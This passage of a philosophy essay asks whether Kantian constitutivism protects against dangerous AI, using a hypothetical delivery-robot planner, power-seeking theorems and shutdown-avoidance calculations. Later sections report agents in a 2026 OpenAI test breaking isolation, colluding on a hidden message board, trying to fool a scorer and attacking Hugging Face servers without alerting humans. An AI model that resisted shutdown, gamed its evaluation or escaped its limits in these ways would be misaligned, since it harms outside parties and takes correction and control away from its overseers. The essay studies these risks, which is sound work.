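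According to Korsgaard, a rational being evaluates her whole maxim, the act together with its end. She asks whether the act is an effective means to the end, and a good planner may determine this more accurately than most people. She also asks whether the maxim could be a principle for everyone, and if she decides that it couldn't, she can give up the end. Nothing in the cart's five steps could lead it to give up delivering bread.

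The planner is still rational in one sense. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard notes that we call a person rational when her beliefs and actions conform to certain principles, or when she consciously guides her deliberations by them. A planner conforms very well to the principle of taking the means to its ends because the engineers built it that way, just as a calculator conforms to the rules of arithmetic.

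Korsgaard also requires an agent to unify herself. The planner has some unity, because a single score ranks all its options. The trained network may have less, since it might go after bread in one street and porch lamps in the next. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that systems become more agentive partly by acquiring better ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour united in purpose. He thinks engineers will need to supply these through design or training, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. Such mechanisms would make the cart more like Korsgaard's agent in one respect. But the cart would have done nothing to choose its unity, whereas Korsgaard thinks that people achieve much of theirs by choosing the principles they act on.

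For Velleman, an agent must aim to make sense to itself. The planner may well have a description of itself, since it needs the cart's width to steer through a gate, but it doesn't choose routes because they fit that description. Engineers could change this by awarding points whenever the cart did what its model of itself predicted. The cart would then tend to do what it predicted it would do, somewhat like Velleman's agents. He might reply that a bonus for predictability is not an interest in understanding oneself. But even if the cart did qualify, its model of itself could be of a cart that delivers bread ruthlessly, and acting ruthlessly would then make sense to it.

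Gewirth's argument starts from an agent who can say, in the first person, that it is acting for a purpose it regards as good. The planner at least stores something that could be called a purpose, although scoring bread highly is not the same as judging that bread is worth delivering. The trained network need not store even that. We attribute a purpose to it from outside, and we may choose the wrong one, so his argument has no first-person claim to start from.

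A planner might meet some of the less demanding conditions. Its record of the streets works much like beliefs and its score much like a desire, which may be all that Michael Smith requires. If so, the cart would have reasons to leave the garden alone, but it would still choose routes as before.

### How animals act without moral obligations

A machine that fails these conditions may still act, rather than merely be pushed about by outside causes, since Korsgaard thinks that animals act even though they don't reason. The smell of a baking pie can make someone salivate and can also make him go to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action. Korsgaard thinks the difference can't lie just in how efficiently the movement gets him to the pie, because he must also grasp the movement as somehow appropriate. She admits that it is hard to say exactly what this grasp is in an animal that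 doesn't reason, but she is sure that animals have some form of it.

According to Korsgaard, every action involves an *incentive* and a *principle*. The incentive is a representation of something as attractive or aversive in a particular way, and the principle determines what the agent does about it. For a cat whose principle is to chase small scurrying creatures, a mouse's movements are an incentive to give chase. Humans can choose their principles, whereas an animal's principles are its instincts. Kohler explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals* that Korsgaard needs both elements because, if incentives directly caused an animal's movements, the animal as a whole would not be doing anything. Korsgaard therefore allows animals a modest kind of autonomy, in which they govern themselves by principles that belong to their nature.

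She uses "instinct" to cover learned responses as well as inborn ones. For example, a puppy that has met a porcupine and a beehive learns to see both as things to avoid. She calls an animal "intelligent" if it can add to its responses in this way. Rationality is different, because it requires an animal to be aware of the grounds of its beliefs and actions *as* grounds. A frightened animal is conscious of something fearful, but a rational animal is also conscious that it is afraid and inclined to run, so it can ask whether it should.

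An animal can be very accomplished without this awareness. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, acknowledges that other animals learn much of what they know, use and make tools, and in some cases have local cultural traditions. Kohler gives the plainer example of an animal that can decide which hiding place is best but has no control over what makes one worth choosing, so it chooses its means but not its ends. This also describes the planner well. The trained network is more like the puppy, because experience has shaped its responses and it doesn't examine them.

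The line between rational and non-rational creatures may be less sharp than Korsgaard draws it. In experiments where dolphins, monkeys and rats must tell patterns apart but may skip trials, they skip the hard ones much as people do when they report feeling unsure. One could argue that this control over one's own judgements is enough to make a creature rational, even if it doesn't think about those judgements. On that view, a cart that stopped and called for help whenever its predictions were unreliable might count as rational too. But Korsgaard derives the moral law from the need to endorse or reject the principles we act on, and a creature can skip a hard question without doing either, so the lower standard would count more creatures as rational without showing that the moral law binds them.

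Korsgaard concludes that because animals aren't conscious of their principles, we can't expect them to regulate their conduct by assessing those principles, and so they have no moral obligations. Even philosophers who are willing to praise a dog for its affection would not blame it for being unprincipled. She adds in *Précis of fellow creatures* that it makes no sense to evaluate animals by a standard that doesn't apply to them. This seems right, but a cat still acts, often with great skill, and harms the mouse it kills, even though it does no wrong.

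### Whether a planner is more like an animal or a thermostat

A simple thermostat has a metal strip that bends as it warms and, at a certain temperature, breaks a circuit and turns off the heating. This is more like salivating at the smell of pie than like going to the kitchen. The planner seems closer to the person who goes to the kitchen, because it represents its surroundings, uses those representations to guide its movements, and can correct them when they turn out to be wrong. If the garden gate is locked, the cart updates its map and tries another way.

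On Korsgaard's account, an animal is guided by representations, but it also has a good of its own. Rust and bad petrol are bad for a car in that they stop it working well. She says they aren't really bad for the car itself, because it exists to serve us. Cars and knives have no point of view from which anything could be good or bad. A living thing has the function of maintaining itself and its kind. An animal does this partly by experiencing things as attractive or aversive, so that it pursues what is good for it.

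The cart does look after itself to some extent, since it recharges its battery, and Korsgaard acknowledges that people are getting better at building machines that maintain themselves in various ways. But the cart recharges in order to deliver bread. If its score covered only this morning, and it could deliver two more loaves by running its motor to destruction, it would do so. Engineers could instead write a score that counted only the cart's own continued running. This would still not be enough for Korsgaard, because plants also maintain themselves, and she thinks only beings with conscious selves have a good of the kind that animals pursue. In her 2018 book, also called *Fellow Creatures*, she writes that a conscious machine would be an animal by her definition if its experiences of things as good or bad guided it to pursue its own good.

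The planner therefore finds its way around as an animal does, but like a thermostat it has no good of its own, at least if it isn't conscious. So on Korsgaard's account it probably doesn't act in the sense that a cat does, however well it plans. Kohler suspects that the boundary is less sharp than she allows. He prefers the philosopher Tyler Burge's notion of *primitive agency*, which covers even some movements that perception doesn't guide, and this might make it easier for a planner to count as a simple kind of agent.

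The moral law binds neither animals nor thermostats, so it doesn't bind the planner, whichever the planner resembles more. The resemblance would matter a great deal if we were asking what we owe to machines, since Korsgaard argues that animals have claims on us although they have no duties.

### The objection that such machines are not really intelligent

Wright and Sparks would object to calling the cart intelligent. They think the standard model is mistaken to count a machine as intelligent when it takes sophisticated means to a pointless end. A machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do, they say, "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is. They believe AI researchers have adopted too thin a notion of rationality, as many economists, psychologists and legal theorists did in the twentieth century. They want machines that reason about what their ends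 should be as well as how to achieve them.

Ordinary usage gives this some support. We might hesitate to call a man intelligent if he devoted his life, with great ingenuity, to counting the blades of grass in a park. A constitutivist can go further and say that the cart isn't acting, because to act is to respond to reasons. This is correct on Korsgaard's conception of human action.

The cart would behave the same way if we called it "effective" instead of intelligent and said that it "operates" instead of acts. The garden route would still score 40 and the high street 38.5, so the cart would still go through the garden. Wright and Sparks themselves describe the problem of control as a worry about machines that may be "more intelligent and capable than us", and dropping the word "intelligent" would leave those machines just as capable. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, luccogzest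 makes a similar point about research, arguing that cognitive science won't get far by endlessly debating what intelligence "really is" and needs theories of the mechanisms and forms of agency in which intelligence plays a part.

The objection would be stronger if ignoring reasons made the machine worse at reaching its goal. Some reasons do bear on whether the cart succeeds. The gardener may complain, and the council may ban robot carts. But the planner can predict complaints and bans, and these lower the expected score of the garden route without the cart treating the gardener's interests as reasons. (Whether very capable planning needs something more than this is a separate question.)

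Wright and Sparks have a better case if we read them as recommending what to build. They say that building machines which pursue pointless ends efficiently isn't necessarily progress in AI research, and we can agree while accepting that such machines would work. They also don't ask for anything like Korsgaard's agent. They say that machines may never be capable of the freedom that Kantian autonomy requires, and they hope only for machines that reflect on reasons and respond to them appropriately. Such a machine might be much safer than the bakery's cart. If so, it would be safer because of how its designers built it, since a constitutivist argument about autonomous agents might not apply to it either.

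A system outside the scope of constitutivist norms can't violate them, just as a cat that walks across a chessboard breaks no rule of chess. This leaves constitutivism intact as an account of rational agents, but it doesn't make the system safe, because how much harm the system does depends on its abilities and its goal. It also doesn't give the system permission to do harm, since only a being that can follow norms can use permission. The engineers and the baker are rational agents on any constitutivist's view, so they are required to respect the gardener. They can do so by changing the score or the training, or by keeping the cart in the bakery.

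## Whether optimization alone could cause a catastrophe

A system without obligations can do small-scale harm, as the bakery's cart does when it drives over the seedlings. Destroying humanity is much harder, and one might suspect that only something with a mind could do it. If so, the protective argument could still work, because a mind that powerful would probably be a rational agent.

### The outcome pump

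In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a device that gets things done without a mind. His Outcome Pump contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you set it for heads and flip a coin, you will see heads, because the pump resets time whenever the coin lands tails. You can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If that probability is 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

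In general, suppose a history $h$ would have had probability $P(h)$ without the pump, and the pump resets it with probability $r(h)$. The chance that the user ends up in that history is then proportional to

$$P(h)\,(1-r(h)).$$

In Yudkowsky's story, a man in a wheelchair tries to use the pump to get his mother out of a burning building. He can't give it instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain when pressed, whatever the other settings, but a burning beam falls and kills him as he reaches for it.

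The button makes histories in which someone presses it very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a regrettable outcome that kills the man before he can press it. The pump has no interest in defending itself against correction and doesn't know that the man exists, even though his death looks like self-defense.

The pump isn't malicious either, and some settings are much safer than others. Suppose firefighters have one chance in a hundred of carrying the mother out to the pavement, and the gas main has one chance in a million of exploding. If the pump is equally likely to keep any history in which she gets out, a rescue is ten thousand times as likely as an explosion. But suppose it keeps only one in a billion of the histories in which she reaches the pavement, and one in ten thousand of those in which an explosion throws her much further. The rescue then has a weight of $10^{-2} \times 10^{-9}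 = 10^{-11}$ and the explosion a weight of $10^{-6} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-10}$, so the explosion is ten times as likely. The danger comes from rewarding extreme outcomes strongly enough to outweigh how unlikely they are.

Yudkowsky goes further and concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In his example, the user's mother falls from a window and breaks her neck after the user forbids explosions. His conclusion seems too strong for a modest wish that could come true in an ordinary way. It is more plausible for large wishes that ordinary events would almost never fulfil, because whatever fulfils them will be something strange.

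Nobody can build an outcome pump, so the story shows only that steering the world towards an outcome doesn't by definition require a mind. A real machine would have to predict outcomes, as a planner does, instead of undoing the unwanted ones.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

A planner, like the pump, might avoid correction without caring about itself. The usual explanation is *instrumental convergence*, which Bostrom set out in 2012 alongside the orthogonality thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as self-preservation, keeping their present goals, improving their abilities and acquiring resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares such agents to drivers, who have many different destinations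 but almost all sometimes have to stop for fuel.

Suppose engineers intend to switch a planner off. If it lets them, the result is outcome D. If it stops them, it can bring about outcome A, B or C. We don't know how the planner scores the four outcomes, so we treat the scores as independent random draws from the same distribution, with no ties.

Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest score. D has the highest score a quarter of the time, and in those cases the planner does best by accepting shutdown. The rest of the time one of the others is highest, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on gives access to $n$ other outcomes, the probability is

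$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 90 per cent for nine outcomes and 99 per cent for ninety-nine.

Take a planner that gives A a score of 0.2, B 0.7, C 0.4 and D 0.6. It predicts that the engineers' visit will lead to D, so it chooses a plan that leads to B, which scores higher. It has to predict that pressing a certain switch makes B unreachable, but it doesn't have to represent the switch as its own. If the switch controlled some other machine that the plan depended on, the planner would protect that machine by the same calculation. It does all this without using any conception of itself, fear of ending or wish to continue.

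The figure of 3/4 relies on the simplifying assumptions that the planner can always prevent the shutdown without penalty and that its scores are unrelated to what its makers wanted. If the engineers gave D the top score, the planner would let them switch it off. The figure also depends on how we count outcomes. If there were three ways of being off, and the planner scored them separately, staying on would be best only half the time. A planner that stays on may also do no harm, for example if it just sits in a garage with its lights on.

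### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with *Markov decision processes*, simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the machine can take certain actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards weighted by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

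The theorems don't depend on goals being random. Any four different scores, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the outcomes A, B, C and D in 24 ways. D gets the highest score in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, which is again three quarters. Turner and colleagues likewise take a reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and ask which action is best for most of the rearrangements. This is what they mean when they say that optimal policies "tend" to do something.

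They define the *power* of a state as roughly how well a machine could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the machine can expect from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the machine doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the machine can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A state from which the machine can choose between two others and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

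In this framework, shutdown is a state that a machine can't leave. Turner and colleagues prove that, when only average long-run reward matters, most reward functions make it optimal not to end up in any one particular resting place if at least two others are available. A machine may still pass through a resting place that it can leave, as a robot might idle in the middle of a room. But it can't leave shutdown, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. If we replace only the score with some other reward function, most replacements still favour staying away from the ghosts, because a player who stays alive can do more.

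The theorems answer a common complaint that fears about power-seeking machines come from treating them as people. In these proofs, the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment, in which some actions leave more possibilities open than others. The proofs do not assume that the machine has a drive for dominance or an inner life.

But the proofs apply to a simplified world. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that even learned policies that do better than humans are rarely optimal. Their claim about "most" reward functions also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good reward functions. They acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage the bad kinds of power-seeking.

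Power in their sense can also be harmless. A robot crossing a room that contains a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, because that would reduce the robot's options. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies that give enough weight to the distant future would tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents. They say they do not yet understand formally when a machine's gain in power leaves humans worse off.

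Later work relaxed the requirement of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many ways of making decisions, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Roughly, a decision-maker is "retargetable" if changing some setting inside it would redirect it towards other outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on. A trained network may not meet that condition. One that has learned to follow lit porch lamps, for example, isn't really optimizing bread deliveries, so the prediction is more secure for planners than for trained networks.

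### How much the critics take away

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes Bostrom's claim that certain things, such as resources, would raise the chances of reaching a wide range of goals from his claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first, because something can be useful and still not be worth the trouble of getting it.

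The bakery's cart expects 38.5 points if it drives along the high street in the normal way. Suppose it could also seize control of the city's traffic lights, turn them all green and deliver all forty loaves. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the council would notice and impound the cart before it delivered anything, this plan would be worth only 0.9 × 40, or 36 points, and the cart would leave the lights alone. If the cart were better at avoiding notice and the chance were 1 per cent, the plan would be worth 39.6 points and the cart would seize the lights. So Thorstad's distinction is a good reason to expect restraint from weak planners, but a weaker reason to expect it from very capable ones, for which seizing power might carry little risk.

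Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its basic desires were selected at random. One bias he finds is towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose a planner can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, with all four scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The value of the coin toss is the average of two scores, so it is rarely very high. It is the best choice 7 times in 24, or about 29 per cent of the time, rather than the third one might expect.

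Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. He doesn't find biases towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he thinks the ones he does find at best weakly support the conclusion that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe. This seems right for goals selected at random. But Gallow and Turner both find a tendency to keep options open, which is the tendency that matters most for shutdown.

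Bostrom's argument assumes that getting resources, for example, promotes an agent's goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what promoting a goal consists in. On one view, an action promotes a goal by making it more probable, and on another, promotion depends on how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that accepting either view undermines Bostrom's argument for his alarming conclusions. This may be a serious problem for anyone trying to show that intelligent agents in general have reason to seek power. It is less of a problem for the prediction about the planner with four outcomes, because that planner compares scores and takes the highest, which requires no account of promotion.

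*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions whether instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to it. Even if this argument is correct, a planner like the bakery's cart will tend to keep the score it now uses, whether or not rationality requires it to.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AI systems might want some power but doubt that this would lead them to destroy humanity. States seek power without obliterating every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. It is reasonable to hope for similar restraint from a machine whose score gives human welfare some weight. A planner whose score omits people has no such reason to hold back, though it might still avoid a war that would use too many resources.

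Together these objections make a catastrophe look much less certain than Bostrom suggested. But they are about how often a planner would seek power and how far it would go. None of them assumes that a machine must reflect on its goals to be dangerous, so they don't help a constitutivist who claims that only rational agents could threaten us.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described what a system would need in order to threaten humanity by seeking power. There are three conditions:

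- *Advanced capability.* The system does better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategic planning, engineering and persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes plans in pursuit of objectives and carries them out, guided by models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained and kept power over people and its surroundings.

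Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is dangerous but doesn't respond when people start cleaning it up. A machine that met his conditions might work against efforts to stop it, but the conditions don't require it to be a rational agent in the constitutivist sense.

Advanced capability is a matter of how well a system performs, and programs already outplay every human at chess without evaluating whether winning matters. Persuasion requires understanding people who reflect on their reasons, but a system could do this by predicting which arguments would move them, without being moved by any argument itself. The planner already meets the condition of agentic planning in its basic form.

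Strategic awareness comes closest to self-constitution, since a system that meets it will probably have a description of itself. It may represent the fact that it runs on certain computers, that people can switch these off, and that it would achieve more with extra ones. But these are facts about an object in the world, like the width of the cart. Korsgaard's agent must also see its own motives as something it can accept or reject, and Carlsmith's conditions don't require that. A system could meet all three while treating every threat to its goal as an obstacle. (It may be that a system can't plan far ahead without reflecting on its goals. That would be a further claim about how minds work, and it isn't one of the conditions.)

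### Catastrophes without a single agent

The three abilities also don't need to be in the same system. A government might own a machine that has no objectives of its own but is extremely good at breaking into computers and influencing opinion. Officials could choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and leave the rest to the machine. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked a little like this. People did all the planning, and the program just did the damage. With far more capable software, a few people might be able to take control of a country, or do worse.

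One could say that the officials and their machine together form a system that meets all of Carlsmith's conditions, but the machine's part in the catastrophe wouldn't depend on its being an agent. The officials, like the baker, would be obliged to respect people, but the obligation wouldn't help their victims if the officials ignored it.

Andrew Critch, one of Turner's co-authors, has argued that a catastrophe could happen without anyone planning it. In his example, companies automate one job after another, including the managers' jobs, because automated companies are faster and cheaper. They trade more and more with one another, and people find it harder to follow what the companies are doing. Eventually their industry uses up resources that humans need to survive. A company that held back would lose business to one that didn't, so replacing any one company or machine would make little difference.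 Critch calls pressures like these "agent-agnostic", meaning that they lead to the same result no matter who carries out the steps.

Critch's story is a scenario rather than evidence, and it assumes that governments fail to step in in time. But it raises a new difficulty for the protective argument. Some of the machines in these companies might be rational agents that respect people, but if that respect made them slower or more expensive, competition would tend to replace them with machines that lacked it. The constitutivist's conclusion could then be true of every rational agent in the economy and still have little effect on the economy's direction.

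Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that ordinary goal-directed machines would be dangerous in the way that Bostrom and Carlsmith fear. She points out that "goal-directed" systems range from one that ranks every possible future of the universe and always works towards the best it can reach, to one that reliably books flights and has no consistent preferences about anything else. Businesses have obvious reasons to want the second kind, but it is less clear that they have reasons to want the first, or that training tends to turn the second into the first. Grace also thinks it is unclear how goal-directed a system would have to be to be dangerous.

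This is a good objection to the assumption that any useful agent must be a ruthless maximizer. It also makes the planner example less applicable to real software, since the example assumes that the planner always picks the highest score. But if Grace is right, the flight-booker is safe because it doesn't pursue its goal very far, not because it respects people. It would be no more a rational agent in Korsgaard's sense than the planner is. Grace's argument also leaves a question about evidence, because a system can be far from a perfect maximizer and still pursue one task much further than anyone intended.

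### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents were language models that could use software tools to work on long tasks, and they were taking part in a test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around these restrictions, exchanged messages, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

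Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main unauthorized message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

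Because of a fault in the test, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do in the intended way. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they began a large joint effort to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made this check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

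Accounts of the agents' motive differ somewhat. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report still names the search for solutions online as a main cause, but adds that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues treat the scorer as the main motive. They had an AI system analyse the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the AI analyst was often unreliable and may have been too charitable to the agents.

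In both reports, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product, like the seedlings ruined in delivering bread. This is good evidence that a system can do serious and unauthorized things to outsiders without a hostile final goal. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the damage was limited and the agents were running without the protections that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

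The incident also supports instrumental convergence only in part. Two thirds of the 100 sampled agents showed an interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI observed that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Bostrom would predict. But some agents also gave up their own chance of success instead of keeping their options open, ending their runs early or risking a crash so that others could learn something about the scorer. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorized cooperation grew out of training models to work together.

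It is harder to say whether any of these agents was a rational agent in the constitutivist sense. Their recorded reasoning often reads like that of a person stepping back from an impulse. One noted that its instructions covered the target server but not Hugging Face. Another saw what the group was doing, called it malicious and stayed out. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data, because it considered this social engineering, and the other agent dropped the idea. Far more often, the doubts changed nothing. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

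A constitutivist could read these records in two ways. Perhaps the agents could reflect on what they were doing, saw that it was wrong and did it anyway. In that case they were rational agents, and their rationality didn't protect Hugging Face. Or perhaps the words about ethics were a learned pattern that had little influence on what the system did next, in which case the agents were more like the trained cart and had no obligations. The investigation couldn't settle this and wasn't meant to; its scope excluded even how the behaviour had arisen in training.

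It is also unclear what would count as the agent. The runs that refused and the runs that attacked came from at most a few models, and probably mostly from the same one. If each run is a separate candidate, some may have met Korsgaard's condition and others not. If the candidate is the model, it both condemned the attack and carried it out, which is a poor example of a unified will. The group on the message board is a third possibility, since it divided up work and enforced some decisions. But its members got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop, so it seems to have been even less unified than the model.

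## Whether greater capability requires reflective agency

The Hugging Face agents were nowhere near able to overpower humanity. A constitutivist could therefore accept everything that happened in July 2026 and still hope that a machine able to overpower humanity would have to be a rational agent. Perhaps nobody can win a long struggle against clever opponents without examining their own thinking, revising their plans and eventually asking what the struggle is for. If so, a machine would become subject to constitutivist norms as its abilities grew.

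### Self-monitoring, subgoals and self-government

Suppose a company puts a very capable planner in charge of its paperclip business and gives it one point for every paperclip it makes. To do well, the planner needs *self-monitoring*, such as noticing that its forecasts of the steel price have been too low for six weeks or that it is running out of memory. It also has to manage its subgoals. If it has been saving up to buy an iron mine and the mine's price doubles, it should drop that plan and sign a contract with a supplier.

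*Self-government* is judging whether one's own final goals are worth pursuing, and changing them because of that judgement. The planner would govern itself if it asked whether the world needed more paperclips, concluded that it didn't, and closed the factory for that reason.

Only self-government meets Korsgaard's condition, because her agent must be able to give up the purpose of an act and not just the act. A machine that could threaten humanity would almost certainly monitor itself and manage its subgoals, because it couldn't achieve much otherwise. That doesn't show that it would govern itself, though the abilities are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "reflection" for all three. They could even appear in successive lines of the same log, with "I was too optimistic" as an example of self-monitoring, "I should give up on the mine" of managing subgoals, and "I should give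 up on paperclips" of self-government.

Korsgaard may have encouraged this inference. McLear (2020), reviewing *Fellow Creatures*, suggests that she conflates representing oneself as the subject of one's mental states with controlling those states. In her view, a person can endorse and control her beliefs and desires because she grasps the concept "I". But the animals that skip hard pattern trials seem to control their mental states despite having little or no ability to represent their own minds. They appear to notice a clash between two impressions of the same pattern and hold back the first.

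A machine could also have self-representation without control. The planner might repeatedly write "I underestimate steel prices" in its log and go on underestimating them, because its forecasts don't use the log. If engineers connected the two, the planner would correct its errors. It would still make paperclips, because correcting forecasts doesn't give it control over its final goal. Similarly, the animals in those experiments held back a judgement about a pattern, but nothing in the results suggests that they reconsidered wanting the reward.

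### Whether a wider view takes in one's own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, offer the most direct argument that a dangerous machine would be able to question its goals. They think the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that superintelligent AI would escape human control, they imagine something like human intelligence, but greater. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, which is the same as Bostrom's instrumental rationality. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense of "intelligence", but they deny that the two together show that we are in danger.

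Müller and Cannon point out that programs already play Go and chess at superhuman levels without threatening anyone. Such a program has no information about anything outside its game, which they call its "frame". To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the frame and realise, for instance, that it could win more often with a larger electricity supply. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine with the general's kind of intelligence could also step back far enough to consider its own goal.

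Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the usual picture, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. Humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so they think anyone who expects a general intelligence not to do so needs a substantial new argument.

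The general is not a very good example, though, because in giving up the battle for the sake of the war she is managing subgoals. She would be governing herself if she asked whether her country should be fighting the war. In another of Müller and Cannon's examples, an adult lets a child win at chess, but the adult presumably cared about the child before the game began. They also mention a player who feels morally obliged to stop because something more important has come up. This is closer to self-government, but it shows only that humans can govern themselves, not that a wider frame requires it.

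The line between the program's thoughts is also less arbitrary than it seems, at least for a planner. The possibility that someone will turn it off changes how many wins it expects, while the claim that Go is unimportant doesn't. AlphaGo+++ could understand that claim well enough to predict who would agree with it and still have no use for it in choosing a plan.

Müller and Cannon concede that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They think this would be a different problem from the one people usually describe. But a constitutivist's hope that dangerous machines will be reflective depends on this problem never arising.

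### Why a machine would keep its goal

Bostrom has an argument of the kind Müller and Cannon ask for. He thinks most intelligent agents would have a reason to protect their final goals from change (*goal-content integrity*), because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them.

Suppose the paperclip planner scores futures by the number of paperclips in them. It predicts 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and only 10 if it adopts a moral goal, because it would then close most of its factories. It therefore keeps its goal, even though the future with the moral goal might be far better for everyone. The calculation would be the same if paperclips were objectively worthless, so it doesn't depend on the relativist idea that no goal is better than another.

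Dung uses this reasoning to answer Müller and Cannon. He accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals, but argues that this ability gives it no motive to change them. On his account, the orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence might not want to reflect on its final goals, not that it would be unable to.

The planner might even have a reason to avoid reflecting on its goal. If its design left a 5 per cent chance that reflection would convert it to a moral goal, reflecting would have an expected score of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10, or 95.5. It would do better not to reflect unless doing so brought in at least 4.5 paperclips in some other way. Bostrom makes the related point that an agent has no general reason to seek cognitive improvements that don't serve its goals. He mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable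 rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom exempts subgoals from his argument, since an intelligent agent will change those routinely. He also lists situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- It may need others to see that it has a trustworthy goal before they will deal with it.
- Others may have preferences about its goals, which it could have reasons to satisfy or frustrate.
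- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal may cost more to store than it is worth.

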